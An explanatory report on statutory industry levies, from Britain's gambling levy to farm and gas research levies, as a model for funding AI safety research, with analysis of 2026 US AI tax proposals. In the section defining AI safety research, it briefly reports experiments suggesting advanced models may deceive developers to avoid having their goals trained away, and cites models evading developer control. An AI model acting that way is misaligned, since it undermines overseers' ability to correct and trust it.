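# Statutory research levies on industry as a model for funding AI safety research

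## What a statutory research levy is

A statutory research levy is a charge that the law imposes on an industry to raise money reserved for research. Farmers, gas pipeline operators, health insurers and gambling companies have paid such levies. In recent years, some writers on AI policy have proposed a similar charge on the companies that build the most capable AI models, to fund public research on the dangers of those models. Existing levies differ considerably in who pays, who spends the money and what the research is for, and these differences matter for the AI proposal.

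### The parts of a levy

Britain's levy on gambling operators, which began in April 2025, illustrates most parts of a statutory research levy. The payer is the firm legally liable for the charge. The UK Government's *Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* require every company with a gambling operating licence, from online casinos to bingo halls, to pay unless its bill would be £10 or less. The payer may pass the cost on to its customers. A bookmaker can do this by offering worse odds, and a pipeline company can add its levy to the price of gas.

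The levy base is the quantity used to calculate the bill. For most gambling operators, it is roughly the stakes they take in minus the winnings they pay out. Other levies are based on the number of insured people or the volume of gas. The bill is the base multiplied by a rate. Under the gambling levy, online casinos and bookmakers pay 1.1%, casinos and betting shops with physical premises generally pay 0.5%, and lotteries pay 0.1%. An online casino that took £50 million in stakes and paid out £46 million would have a base of £4 million and owe £44,000. A physical casino with the same base would owe £20,000.

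The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the levy. Operators must pay before 1 October each year, and the Commission must revoke the licence of any operator that fails to pay, unless the failure is due to an administrative error.

A levy also needs a recipient and an earmark, which is a legal rule reserving revenue for a stated purpose. *DCMS settles RET Levy orders and activates stake limits* (SBC News, 2024) reports that half of the British levy goes to the health service for treatment, 30% to preventing harm, and 20% to UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of science, for a research programme on gambling. Only that last 20% is strictly a research levy. The government's guidance page, *Statutory gambling levy*, puts one year's proceeds at just under £120 million, which would make the research share about £24 million.

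One body can collect a levy while another decides how the money is spent. The Gambling Commission collects and administers the gambling levy under the strategic direction of ministers, who decided how to divide the money. Under other levies, the payers sit on the board that picks the projects. An arrangement is at arm's length when the payers cannot choose the topics, the researchers or what is published.

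Finally, a levy may have a sunset, a date on which it expires unless lawmakers renew it. The American fee on health insurers has one. Under the British regulations, twelve-month levy periods follow one another with no end date.

### Taxes, fines, fees, gifts and settlements

Governments and courts have other ways of taking money from an industry, and people often confuse them with levies. A general tax is also compulsory, but the money goes into the common budget, which the legislature spends as it sees fit. An AI company's corporation tax might fund safety research one year and roads the next. A scheme that reserves the money for something other than research is not a research levy either. The proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund would pay out 5% of its value every year, but the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* lists the uses as direct payments to citizens, health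 care, education and housing, and does not include research.

A levy falls on every firm in the industry and implies no wrongdoing, whereas a fine punishes a breach of the law. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer of advanced AI for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that obeys the law pays no fine, so research that depended on fines would run short of money whenever companies complied.

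The closest thing to a levy in American AI law so far is a supervision fee, which pays for the regulator's own work. The same New York act requires large developers to pay a pro rata share of the cost of administering it, and a developer that has not paid may not develop or deploy its most powerful models in the state. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has authorised similar fees, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. These fees already have much of what a levy needs, including a list of payers, a way of dividing the bill, a collector and, in New York, a sanction. But the regulator's costs limit the total, and the money pays for officials to read filings and incident reports. The New York office will also publish a yearly report on incidents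 and model safety from 2028, but this falls short of a research programme.

A donor decides how much to give, what to fund and whether to give again. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. The contributions that British gambling operators made before 2025 fell between a donation and a levy, because their licences required them to contribute to research, prevention and treatment but let each operator choose how much.

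Some lawsuit settlements also pay for research. In 1998, the large American cigarette makers settled with the states and agreed, among other things, to fund a foundation for research and education on smoking. But settlements tend to come late because they require a plaintiff and an alleged harm, whereas a levy can pay for research before anyone has been hurt.

### Why firms underfund research they share

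Some research helps every firm in an industry, whoever pays for it. If a laboratory publishes a better way to find leaks in gas pipes, every pipeline company can use it without leaving less for the others. Economists call such research a public good. Each firm is tempted to free-ride by letting its rivals pay for the research and then using the results.

Suppose five firms of equal size would all benefit from a study, which can be of any size. Every $1 million spent on it is worth $400,000 to each firm, so the industry as a whole gets back $2 million. Each firm decides independently whether to contribute $2 million. The table shows one firm's benefit minus its own payment, in millions of dollars.

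| Number of other firms that pay | If this firm pays | If this firm does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

In every row the firm is $1.2 million better off keeping its money, because the $2 million it would pay returns only $800,000 to it and the rest of the benefit goes to its rivals. All five firms face the same choice, so none of them pays and each gains nothing, when each could have gained $2 million if all had paid. A law that makes all five pay gets them that gain, and the firms might well vote for it.

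The result depends on the assumptions. A firm so large that it would gain more than the whole cost of the study will pay for it alone. Or suppose the study costs $10 million, cannot be scaled down, and is worth $4 million to each firm. Three firms could then split the bill at about $3.3 million each and still gain, though each would rather be one of the two firms that benefit without paying. Small groups can also negotiate and sign contracts, which is much harder for thousands of wheat growers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of firms building the most advanced AI systems in the United States at only five to ten. Free-riding on its own is therefore a weaker argument for a levy on AI companies than for a levy on farmers.

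### Research that payers want and research they may resist

The five firms in the table all wanted the study. Suppose instead that the study tests whether their product harms its users, and that a clear answer would cost each firm $4 million in lost sales but spare the public $50 million of harm. No firm will pay for this study alone, and the five won't agree to pay for it together, because they have no gain to share. They would turn it down even if it were free. A levy can still fund the study, but it would now work against the payers' common interest instead of serving it.

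Farmers in Australia and the United States pay levies on what they produce, and the money funds research on their own crops and livestock and, often, marketing. The Gas Research Institute, an American body founded in 1976, was funded mainly by a surcharge on the gas that interstate pipelines carried. It researched gas supply and gas-burning equipment. In both cases the payers wanted the research but would not have paid for it individually.

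The gambling levy pays for research on the harm that gambling does, which operators may not want studied. The American fee on health insurers helps fund the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which Congress created in 2010 to compare medical treatments. Insurers will welcome some of its findings more than others. For example, they will be happier to learn that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one than that the expensive drug works better.

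Who should control the money depends a good deal on the sort of research it funds. Wheat growers know which diseases are ruining their wheat, so there is a decent case for letting them choose the projects. If casinos chose the studies on gambling addiction, they would have a strong incentive to choose ones that wouldn't hurt their business. The sort of research also affects how to interpret complaints from payers. When farmers complain about their levy, the research probably isn't much use to them. It is harder for an outsider to tell why a bookmaker is complaining, because the research may be poor, or it may be good and unwelcome.

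### Frontier developers and AI safety research

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are well-known examples. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws about such companies, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had three bills before it in early December 2026 and had passed none of them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

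The state laws cover the same kinds of developers. In New York, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including those of its affiliates. California uses the same two figures (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois definitions as materially identical.

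The computing figure is already becoming outdated. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold ten times lower, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Computing is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for instance, whether a developer should include the operations it spent on generating artificial training data, or on runs that crashed and had to start again. They would define the company by its spending instead, and suggest $1 billion a year on AI research and development as one possible threshold. In California, a state department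 must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions.

AI safety research is research on measuring, preventing and controlling serious harm from AI systems. New York law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Safety researchers test whether models can do such things and look for ways to stop them. Early experiments give some evidence that advanced models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts dispute whether models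 would behave like that outside the laboratory.

Some AI safety research would benefit the companies that pay for it, as gas research does, and some could hurt them, as gambling research can. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so every developer would want it. A test showing that a model already on sale can help to build a weapon could delay a release or lead to regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar problem with any law that applies only once a model has proved dangerous, because it would give developers a reason not to look for dangers. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't claim that companies have behaved this way. Still, it suggests that a levy on the farm model, in which the payers choose the projects, would suit only part of the field.

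Researchers outside the companies have no product to sell, and a published safety finding is a public good like the leak detector, so somebody else has to pay them. They currently depend on philanthropy, government grants (including some from Britain's AI Security Institute) and the developers themselves. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and too small to support independent testing of models, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund.

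The dependence on developers goes beyond money. The companies own the models and know the most about how they made them. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the public now relies on these companies to find out what the models can do and how dangerous they are. The two concede that this may be disturbing, and expect it to last for the foreseeable future even under strong regulation. A levy could pay an outside researcher's salary and computing bills, but it would not give that researcher access to an unreleased model unless the law also required it.

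## The case for making frontier AI developers pay for safety research

Supporters of a levy want a law that makes every frontier developer pay into a fund for safety research and gives the developers no control over how the fund spends the money. Few people have published a proposal for exactly this, and the best arguments for it come mostly from writers defending similar ideas, such as an AI tax, a compulsory insurance scheme or a public institute for testing models. They argue that developers create the risk and should pay to study it, that a compulsory charge stops free-riding, that researchers are freer when no company can withdraw their money, and that the revenue would grow with the industry.

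### Developers create the risk

When a company trains a more capable model, its investors stand to profit. If the model helps somebody build a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to the company. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes such a cost should bear it.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to catastrophic risk, arguing that developers capture the gains from frontier models but don't factor the cost of the risk into their decisions about what to build and release. They add that the public suffers some of the harm even if no catastrophe happens, because people live with the fear of one and society has to respond to that fear. Lawsuits after a catastrophe can't correct this. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out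 that neither the company nor its insurer could cover the losses from a large enough disaster, so the charge has to come beforehand.

If the charge is meant to make developers more careful, it has to rise with the danger they create. Trout gives the American indemnity scheme for nuclear power as an example of crude pricing. The government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. A levy of 1% of revenue would have the same fault, since a cautious developer with many customers would pay more than a reckless one with few. A charge that does make developers more careful will do so whatever the government spends the money on.

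A more modest version of the argument fits a research levy better. The public needs safety research because companies are building frontier models, so those companies impose the cost of that research on everyone else. This argument doesn't require estimating the probability or expected harm of a catastrophe, which Faivre and Cen concede would be speculative. The levy only has to cover the cost of the research and divide it fairly. But a government could satisfy the principle just as well by collecting ordinary taxes from AI companies and funding the research from its general budget.

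The comparison with pollution is also imperfect. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the first company to reach a dangerous AI capability probably adds more risk than a rival that matches it six months later. The rival may still add some risk of its own by releasing a model with weaker safeguards. This difference would be a reason to charge the leading developer a larger share of the levy than its share of the industry's revenue, but it is hard to see how a law would measure it.

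### Free-riding and the careful firm

Even among so few developers, free-riding is likely to hold back some kinds of safety research more than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes gradual improvements to existing safety methods, which companies have carried out extensively, from exploratory research on new ones. A company that improves its own training method soon has a better product. Exploratory research is expensive at the start and may fail, and rivals can copy it if it succeeds. The paper infers from the general economics of research that companies are probably doing too little exploratory research. Insurers are unlikely to fill the gap, because they have little reason to fund speculative techniques unrelated to their policyholders' existing products.

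On this argument, the levy should pay for research that companies would not otherwise do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) tries to predict which safety research companies will do themselves. Governments and donors could use such a prediction to look for gaps, though the paper cautions that they would also have to consider how promising the neglected research is and whether it might do harm.

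A compulsory charge also keeps a generous company from falling behind its rivals. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $10 billion, and one gives 1% of it, or $100 million, to outside researchers. Its rival can read the published results for free and spend its own $100 million on chips. Under a levy, both would pay, and neither would gain on the other. Faivre and Cen similarly describe testing tools, technical standards and systems for reporting incidents as shared infrastructure that "no single company will fully fund on its own".

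The protection is only partial. Suppose the generous company also spends $300 million a year on in-house safety research and its rival spends nothing. A flat levy charges both the same amount, so the generous company still spends $300 million a year more. Lawmakers could credit in-house research against the levy, but every developer would then have a reason to label ordinary product work as safety research, and developers would keep control of the projects. A levy also doesn't help either company compete with a foreign developer that doesn't have to pay it.

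The free-riding argument supports a levy only if the money is earmarked for research, because a general tax on both companies would put neither at a disadvantage but wouldn't produce any research. The fund doesn't have to be independent of the developers for the argument to hold. If they simply wanted research that none of them would buy alone, they could run the fund themselves.

Safety research might not need a fund. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed that developers reserve a minimum share of their computing power for transparent safety research, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Like a levy, such a rule would stop developers from undercutting one another, but it would not by itself move the research outside their companies. The paper also asks whether the extra computing should be taken from customers or from research on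 more capable models. It finds that if much safety progress happens without dedicated computing, slowing capability research gives that progress more time, while extra computing for safety adds relatively little. A levy large enough to slow developers down might therefore do some good whatever it paid for, but so might any other tax that slowed them down.

### Money that companies cannot withdraw

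The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) calls for independent safety research in the public interest "as a counterweight to research designed by and for industry". The institute, a British research body, had spoken to dozens of people working on AI testing, many of whom said that current practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. Commercial incentives led the large companies to concentrate on model performance and on safety problems that could damage their reputations, at the expense of problems that might matter more to society. The interviews are good evidence of what testers thought in early 2024, but they don't show how much research went undone as a result.

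An article in Tech Policy Press makes the same argument from the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor depended on it for fees. The collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions, and the article concludes that "financial dependence undermines oversight".

A researcher with a grant from an AI developer will probably want another one. Even if the developer never threatens anybody, that gives the researcher a reason to choose a topic the developer likes, word a conclusion gently, or leave an awkward result unpublished. A statutory levy would make this reason much weaker, because the developer would have to pay the same amount whatever the researcher published.

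Requiring developers to pay only partly protects researchers' independence. If the law also lets developers' representatives choose the projects, researchers still have to please them. If a developer instead voluntarily gave a university $500 million, with no right to take it back and no say in how it was spent, the researchers it funded would be fairly safe from that pressure. The advantage of a levy over such a gift is that the money keeps coming and doesn't depend on a company being willing to give it.

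The independence argument therefore holds only if the money is earmarked for research and goes to an arm's-length body. An ordinary tax would not be enough, because a company that disliked a finding could lobby the legislature to cut the next year's grant. Even with an earmark, a researcher whose funding did not come through an independent body might only exchange dependence on a company for dependence on a minister who is courting that company's investment.

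*AI for America* (2025), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, proposes an industry-financed federal trust fund, a separate government account for earmarked revenue, to address both problems. The fund's spending would not depend on Congress's yearly appropriations, and its governance would protect it from "short-term political or business pressures". The plan doesn't specify who would appoint the people running the fund.

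Researchers with independent funding would still need access to the models. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access it had requested to their latest models. The companies had promised such access voluntarily, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted legal powers to compel it.

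### Revenue that grows with the industry

Public spending on AI safety is small compared with the industry's research budgets. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.4 million for four years, or a little over A$7 million a year. Britain allocated about A$460 million to its institute in the 2025 spending review. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. Weatherall, a law professor, uses the comparison to question whether the Australian budget is large enough and does not propose a levy. But supporters of a levy can reasonably add that a fixed percentage of revenue would grow automatically with revenue, while a public budget grows only when politicians increase it.

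Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's RAISE Act, has used this argument for a broader AI tax. He says in *AI Is Moving Fast* that under the tax, "as AI scales, so does the safety net". Faivre and Cen likewise prefer a stream of revenue from the AI sector to relying only on appropriations, which can change with political priorities. They cite American rules that make tobacco companies pay fees towards the cost of regulating tobacco. Their main concern is also the cost of oversight, although they include public research infrastructure in it.

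Growth in revenue helps researchers only if an earmark directs it to them, as Faivre and Cen acknowledge in the case of oversight. The levy base also matters. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A levy on profits would therefore have raised nothing from them during a period of very fast growth, while a levy on revenue would have raised a good deal.

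It is less clear why the research budget should follow revenue. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon costs about the same whether the model has ten million customers or twenty million. The cost probably depends more on how many models there are, how capable they are and how quickly new ones appear. A budget tied to revenue would also fall in a slump, when existing models would still be in use and companies might be cutting their own safety teams. A legislature could let the fund build up reserves in good years to cover slumps, but later governments would be tempted to spend large reserves on something else.

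### Published proposals

In informal online discussions in 2023, people suggested charging AI developers and spending some of the money on safety research. One suggestion was to charge for each training run according to model size and the amount of data, with a threshold to exempt small models. Another was to tax companies' profits from AI. Both aimed mainly to slow AI development, with money for safety research as a useful by-product. Neither included a settled rate.

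Trout's proposal is the clearest since then. Any developer training a model above a threshold would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer get the same result from half the operations, the factor doubles and the effective compute stays the same. This would at least partly avoid the problem that fixed computing thresholds go out of date.

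The fee would also depend on risk, which the government would estimate by regularly surveying experts, most of them independent of the developers, on the likelihood of various disasters. It would reward respondents whose answers were more common than the respondents had predicted, which encourages honesty if people expect most others to be honest. Trout admits that this method needs more testing and gives no figure for the fee.

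Trout suggests spending some of the revenue on safety research through a formula called quadratic financing. Developers would contribute to projects of their choice, and the government would top up the contributions. If developers contribute amounts c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on, the project receives (√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + …)² in total. If four developers contribute $1 million each, the project receives (4 × √$1 million)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer contributes $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing.

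The formula rewards research that many developers want, which is sensible for a technical problem they share. A project that no developer supports gets nothing, however useful it would be to the public. Trout relies on the insurance fees to keep developers interested in the right projects, since research that reduces the risk will also reduce their fees. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for better safeguards, but not for a study that might reveal a new danger and raise everybody's fee. Trout's scheme answers the free-riding argument well but does little for independence.

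The other proposals are vaguer about the levy, about the research or about both.

| Proposal | Levy base | Rate | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 | Effective compute of each training run, priced by risk | No figure given | Projects that developers choose, with public top-ups | Workshop paper |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, May 2024 | None specified | None specified | AI governance in general | Suggestion in a blog post |
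| Senator Kelly's office, September 2025 | Undecided; options include use of power, water and land, advertising profits and windfalls | None specified | Trust fund, mainly for workers and infrastructure | Policy roadmap |
| Bores, April 2026 | Commercial use of AI, alongside shares in AI companies and changes to the tax code | "Modest" | Payments to the public, training for workers, and AI oversight | Campaign proposal |

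Kelly's fund could support testing models before release and research on responsible AI, but these are minor items in a plan about jobs and electricity. The Ada Lovelace Institute's levy would be closer to a supervision fee, because it was meant for the whole cost of regulating AI, which the institute expected to exceed £100 million a year.

Bores announced his plan while running for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes a memo saying that part of the money would help the government to "govern AI safely and fund independent oversight". But the money would become available only after signs of economic disruption, such as a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, so a dangerous model that put nobody out of a job would not trigger any funding.

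Many other American proposals would tax AI for different purposes. Representative Greg Casar's bill, for example, would fund jobs by taxing AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small units of text that models process (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). None of the 34 taxes on Ramzanali's list is specifically a levy for safety research. However, the list sorts taxes by what is taxed, so it is only weak evidence of how people want to spend the money. Consultation responses and party programmes outside the United States may contain other proposals.

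### Facts the case depends on

A levy is worthwhile only if developers are leaving useful safety research undone, in large part because money is short. If skilled researchers or access to unreleased models are scarcer than money, a levy might do little more than raise salaries.

The independence argument depends on how people behave once the law is in force. Researchers funded by the levy must study questions that the payers would rather avoid, and publish the answers. The payers must not regain control through board seats or lobbying. Later governments must leave the fund alone when money is tight or its findings annoy a powerful company. The levies on gambling operators, health insurers and farmers provide evidence on these points.

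Lawmakers must also find a levy base that companies cannot easily shrink or move abroad, and a rate that companies can afford while competing with developers that pay nothing. American gas pipelines had a similar problem with competitors. There is less evidence about the research a levy would fund, because no frontier developer appears to have paid such a levy. The best available evidence comes from the public and charitable programmes that already fund AI safety research.

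## The case for taxing AI companies but funding research from public budgets

Some people may support higher taxes on AI companies but oppose a research levy. On this view, the government should put the money in the general budget and make AI safety research compete for it with hospitals, roads and other science. The argument from public finance is that how much to tax an industry and how much to spend on a particular kind of research are separate decisions, and an earmark makes the spending depend on the tax revenue.

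Suppose a tax high enough to make developers bear the full cost of their risks would raise $5 billion a year, and useful safety research costs $400 million a year. If the law earmarks all the revenue for research, the fund gets $4.6 billion a year more than it can spend well. If lawmakers lower the tax until it raises only $400 million, developers no longer bear the full cost of their risks. Lawmakers could instead earmark 8% of the revenue, which would match what research needs in the first year but probably not in the fifth.

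Several American tax specialists support the tax half of this case. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution want a broad reform of taxes on capital, because the gains from AI will probably go mostly to its owners. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, wants Congress to strengthen the existing corporate and personal income taxes, and argues that these reforms would be necessary even without AI. Their concerns are inequality and revenue, so funding safety research from ordinary budgets extends their position.

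Other bills in Congress would assign AI research and testing to existing agencies. The American Leadership in AI Act would expand research and improve standards and evaluation, according to PYMNTS. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act* would have the National Science Foundation support fellowships and training for people who evaluate and govern AI systems. Bills like these usually set out what an agency should do and leave funding amounts to later appropriations.

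### Arguments about earmarks

A legislature with a common budget can move money to wherever it will do the most good. If the best unfunded project on pandemics is much stronger than the best unfunded project on AI safety, it can fund the pandemic project. An earmark prevents this and ties spending to revenue, which is a poor guide to how much safety research is needed.

One answer is to choose a tax whose revenue does follow the need for spending. In an interview on TaxProf Blog, a defender of a tax on AI use says its revenue would grow as unemployment grew, "so we're tying the solution to the problem". That is plausible for a jobs programme if AI use causes the unemployment. It is harder to find something taxable that rises with the need for safety research. The number of new frontier models released each year might track that need better than revenue does, but it would not reflect a sudden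 increase in what a single model can do.

James Buchanan gave a more general defence of earmarking in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963). In a common budget, voters get public services as a bundle. With an earmarked tax, they can see the price of one service and decide whether they want more or less of it. This works best when the people who pay are also the people who benefit, as with farmers who pay for research on their own crops. It works less well for an AI levy, because a few companies would pay while the public got most of the benefit. Voters might then support too much research because it seemed free to them.

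Critics also worry that a fund with its own revenue faces too little scrutiny and can carry on for years with mediocre projects. A research agency that has to ask for money every year must explain what it did with the last grant, and a legislature can cut a programme that isn't working. The trust fund in Senator Kelly's 2025 plan would be open to this criticism.

Defenders of earmarks can reply that auditors and outside reviewers can examine a fund without the power to cut its budget every year. A yearly budget also gives companies a regular chance to lobby against awkward research. But audits mostly find misspent money. They are worse at finding honest research that nobody needs, which takes someone with the power to stop the funding.

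### How much other funding an earmark displaces

Legislators can also offset an earmark while still complying with it. If a levy raises $100 million for safety research, they can cut general budget funding for the same research by $100 million and spend that money elsewhere. Every dollar of the levy still goes to research, but total research funding doesn't change.

State lotteries in the United States are a good test of earmarking, because many states reserve the profits for schools. In *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (2007), Evans and Zhang found that an extra dollar of earmarked profit raised school spending by more than 50 cents but less than a dollar. States spend roughly a third of their general funds on schools, so one might expect an increase of about 33 cents if the earmark had made no difference. The earmark therefore seems to have worked,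 although a substantial part of the money did not add to school spending.

A levy may displace more existing research funding as time passes. Nora Gordon's *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004) studied Title I, a federal programme that sends money to school districts with many poor children. When new census figures changed how much each district received, spending at first rose by the full amount of any increase, but within three years local governments had offset much of it by contributing less themselves. Title I already had rules against using federal money to replace local money, so a similar rule in an AI levy might not prevent displacement either.

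Both studies concern schools, which already received a great deal of public money. Public spending on AI safety is much smaller, which limits how much a legislature can take away. If a government spends $50 million a year and a levy adds $300 million, research gains at least $250 million even if the government withdraws all its own money. The larger danger is probably to future budgets. A government that would have raised its spending to $200 million without the levy may decide that the levy is enough and spend nothing, in which case the real gain is only $100 million. Nobody can observe the budget that would have existed without the levy, so this displacement would be difficult to prove.

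Whether the lottery evidence favors earmarking depends on how much you trust legislatures to set priorities. Most of the money stays where the law puts it, which people who think legislatures neglect safety research will welcome, while people who trust legislatures will take it as evidence that earmarks distort their priorities.

### What the 2026 proposals would fund

In 2026 American politicians proposed several taxes on AI companies and data centres. Most of the proposals went against the public-finance advice by reserving the money for particular purposes, and safety research was not among the main ones.

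| Proposal | What it would tax | Rate | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders, June | Shares in companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | Half of all shares | Direct payments, health care, education, housing, environment |
| Dario Amodei, June | "Relevant companies", or capital gains | None given | Basic income, if job losses are large and permanent |
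| Senator Mark Warner, July | AI data centres, through temporary tax changes | No single rate | Training and help for workers changing jobs |
| Representative Greg Casar, August | AI tokens or sales of AI services | 2% or 3% at first | A federal jobs programme |
| Senator Ron Wyden, August | Receipts of data-centre operators | Undecided | Undecided, with priority for people AI harms economically |
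| Representative Andrea Salinas, August | Electricity used by data centres | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Senator Mark Kelly, September | Digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Not announced with the bill | Jobs, training, small businesses, unemployment benefits |

Under the Sanders tax, set out in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Whenever it issued more shares later, including to its own employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Journalists often call this a one-time tax of 50%, which is only roughly right. The tax would cover chips, data centres and advanced robots as well as models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every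 year.

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders estimated that the fund's yearly 5% payout, which Congress would have to appropriate, would begin at about $1,000 per person. For 340 million people, that is $340 billion a year, which implies a fund worth about $6.8 trillion. The fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends. The companies would have to pay other shareholders the same dividend per share, bringing total dividends to about $680 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

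The bill reserves nothing for safety research, but it would affect safety through the companies' boards. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors. Those directors would have to promote public safety, along with worker welfare, competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when doing so cost the shareholders money. They could press a company to do more safety research, but the company would still run that research.

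Casar's bill, the U.S. House's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax AI companies at the higher of two amounts. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, gives these as 2% of the market value of the tokens a company processes and 3% of its sales of AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. A company that sold $10 billion of services and processed tokens worth $12 billion would owe $300 million, because 3% of its sales is more than 2% of its tokens' value, which is $240 million. If it also gave away enough free use to bring the value of its tokens to $20 billion, it would owe $400 million. The rates would rise if unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, went above 5%.

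All the receipts would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to hire people in 17 areas of public interest. Leddy's overview of Casar's bill lists scientific research among the areas it would support. A university might win a grant to employ AI safety researchers, but it would compete with child care, housing and many other uses, and the grants are mainly meant to create jobs. The bill also authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for federal statisticians to study how AI affects work. This is public research on harm from AI, but not on the catastrophic harms that safety researchers mostly study.

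Kelly's bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, turned the AI Horizon Fund from the 2025 plan into legislation. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three taxes and an initial appropriation of $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The money would pay for training that leads to jobs and for small-business programmes, and would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. The bill's stated purposes include "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence", which could be read generously to include safety research. But Roll Call lists no safety research programme, although the 2025 plan had mentioned testing models before release. The endorsements in Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*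 (2026) are overwhelmingly about workers.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in an essay that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government could finance a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. The essay separately called for compulsory testing and auditing of AI models, patterned on aircraft regulation, as Huamani reported.

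The money in these proposals would therefore go mainly to workers, direct payments and public services, with some for housing and the environment. Bores's campaign plan, which included money for independent oversight of AI, is a partial exception. The proposals probably favour workers over safety research partly because many voters fear losing their jobs and trade unions can organise support for a bill that helps their members, while safety researchers are a much smaller group. Under any of these taxes, most AI safety research would still depend on the ordinary budget, and the new revenue would help it only by freeing up other money for Congress to spend.

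### Investment and foreign competition

Opponents of AI taxes say the taxes would slow investment and help foreign rivals. This objection applies most strongly to the Sanders tax. A company that wanted to raise $1 billion by selling new shares would have to issue $2 billion worth, because half would go to the government for nothing. Casar's tax is much lighter, but it falls on sales and token use whether or not a company makes a profit. A developer with $10 billion of sales and a loss for the year would have to raise $300 million from its investors or lenders to pay it.

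Companies can also move data centres abroad. Leddy reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low and neutral taxes, said the Warner and Wyden proposals would not cover data centres outside the United States and might drive investment abroad. The analysts prefer taxing profits, which protects investment but would exempt any developer that still loses money.

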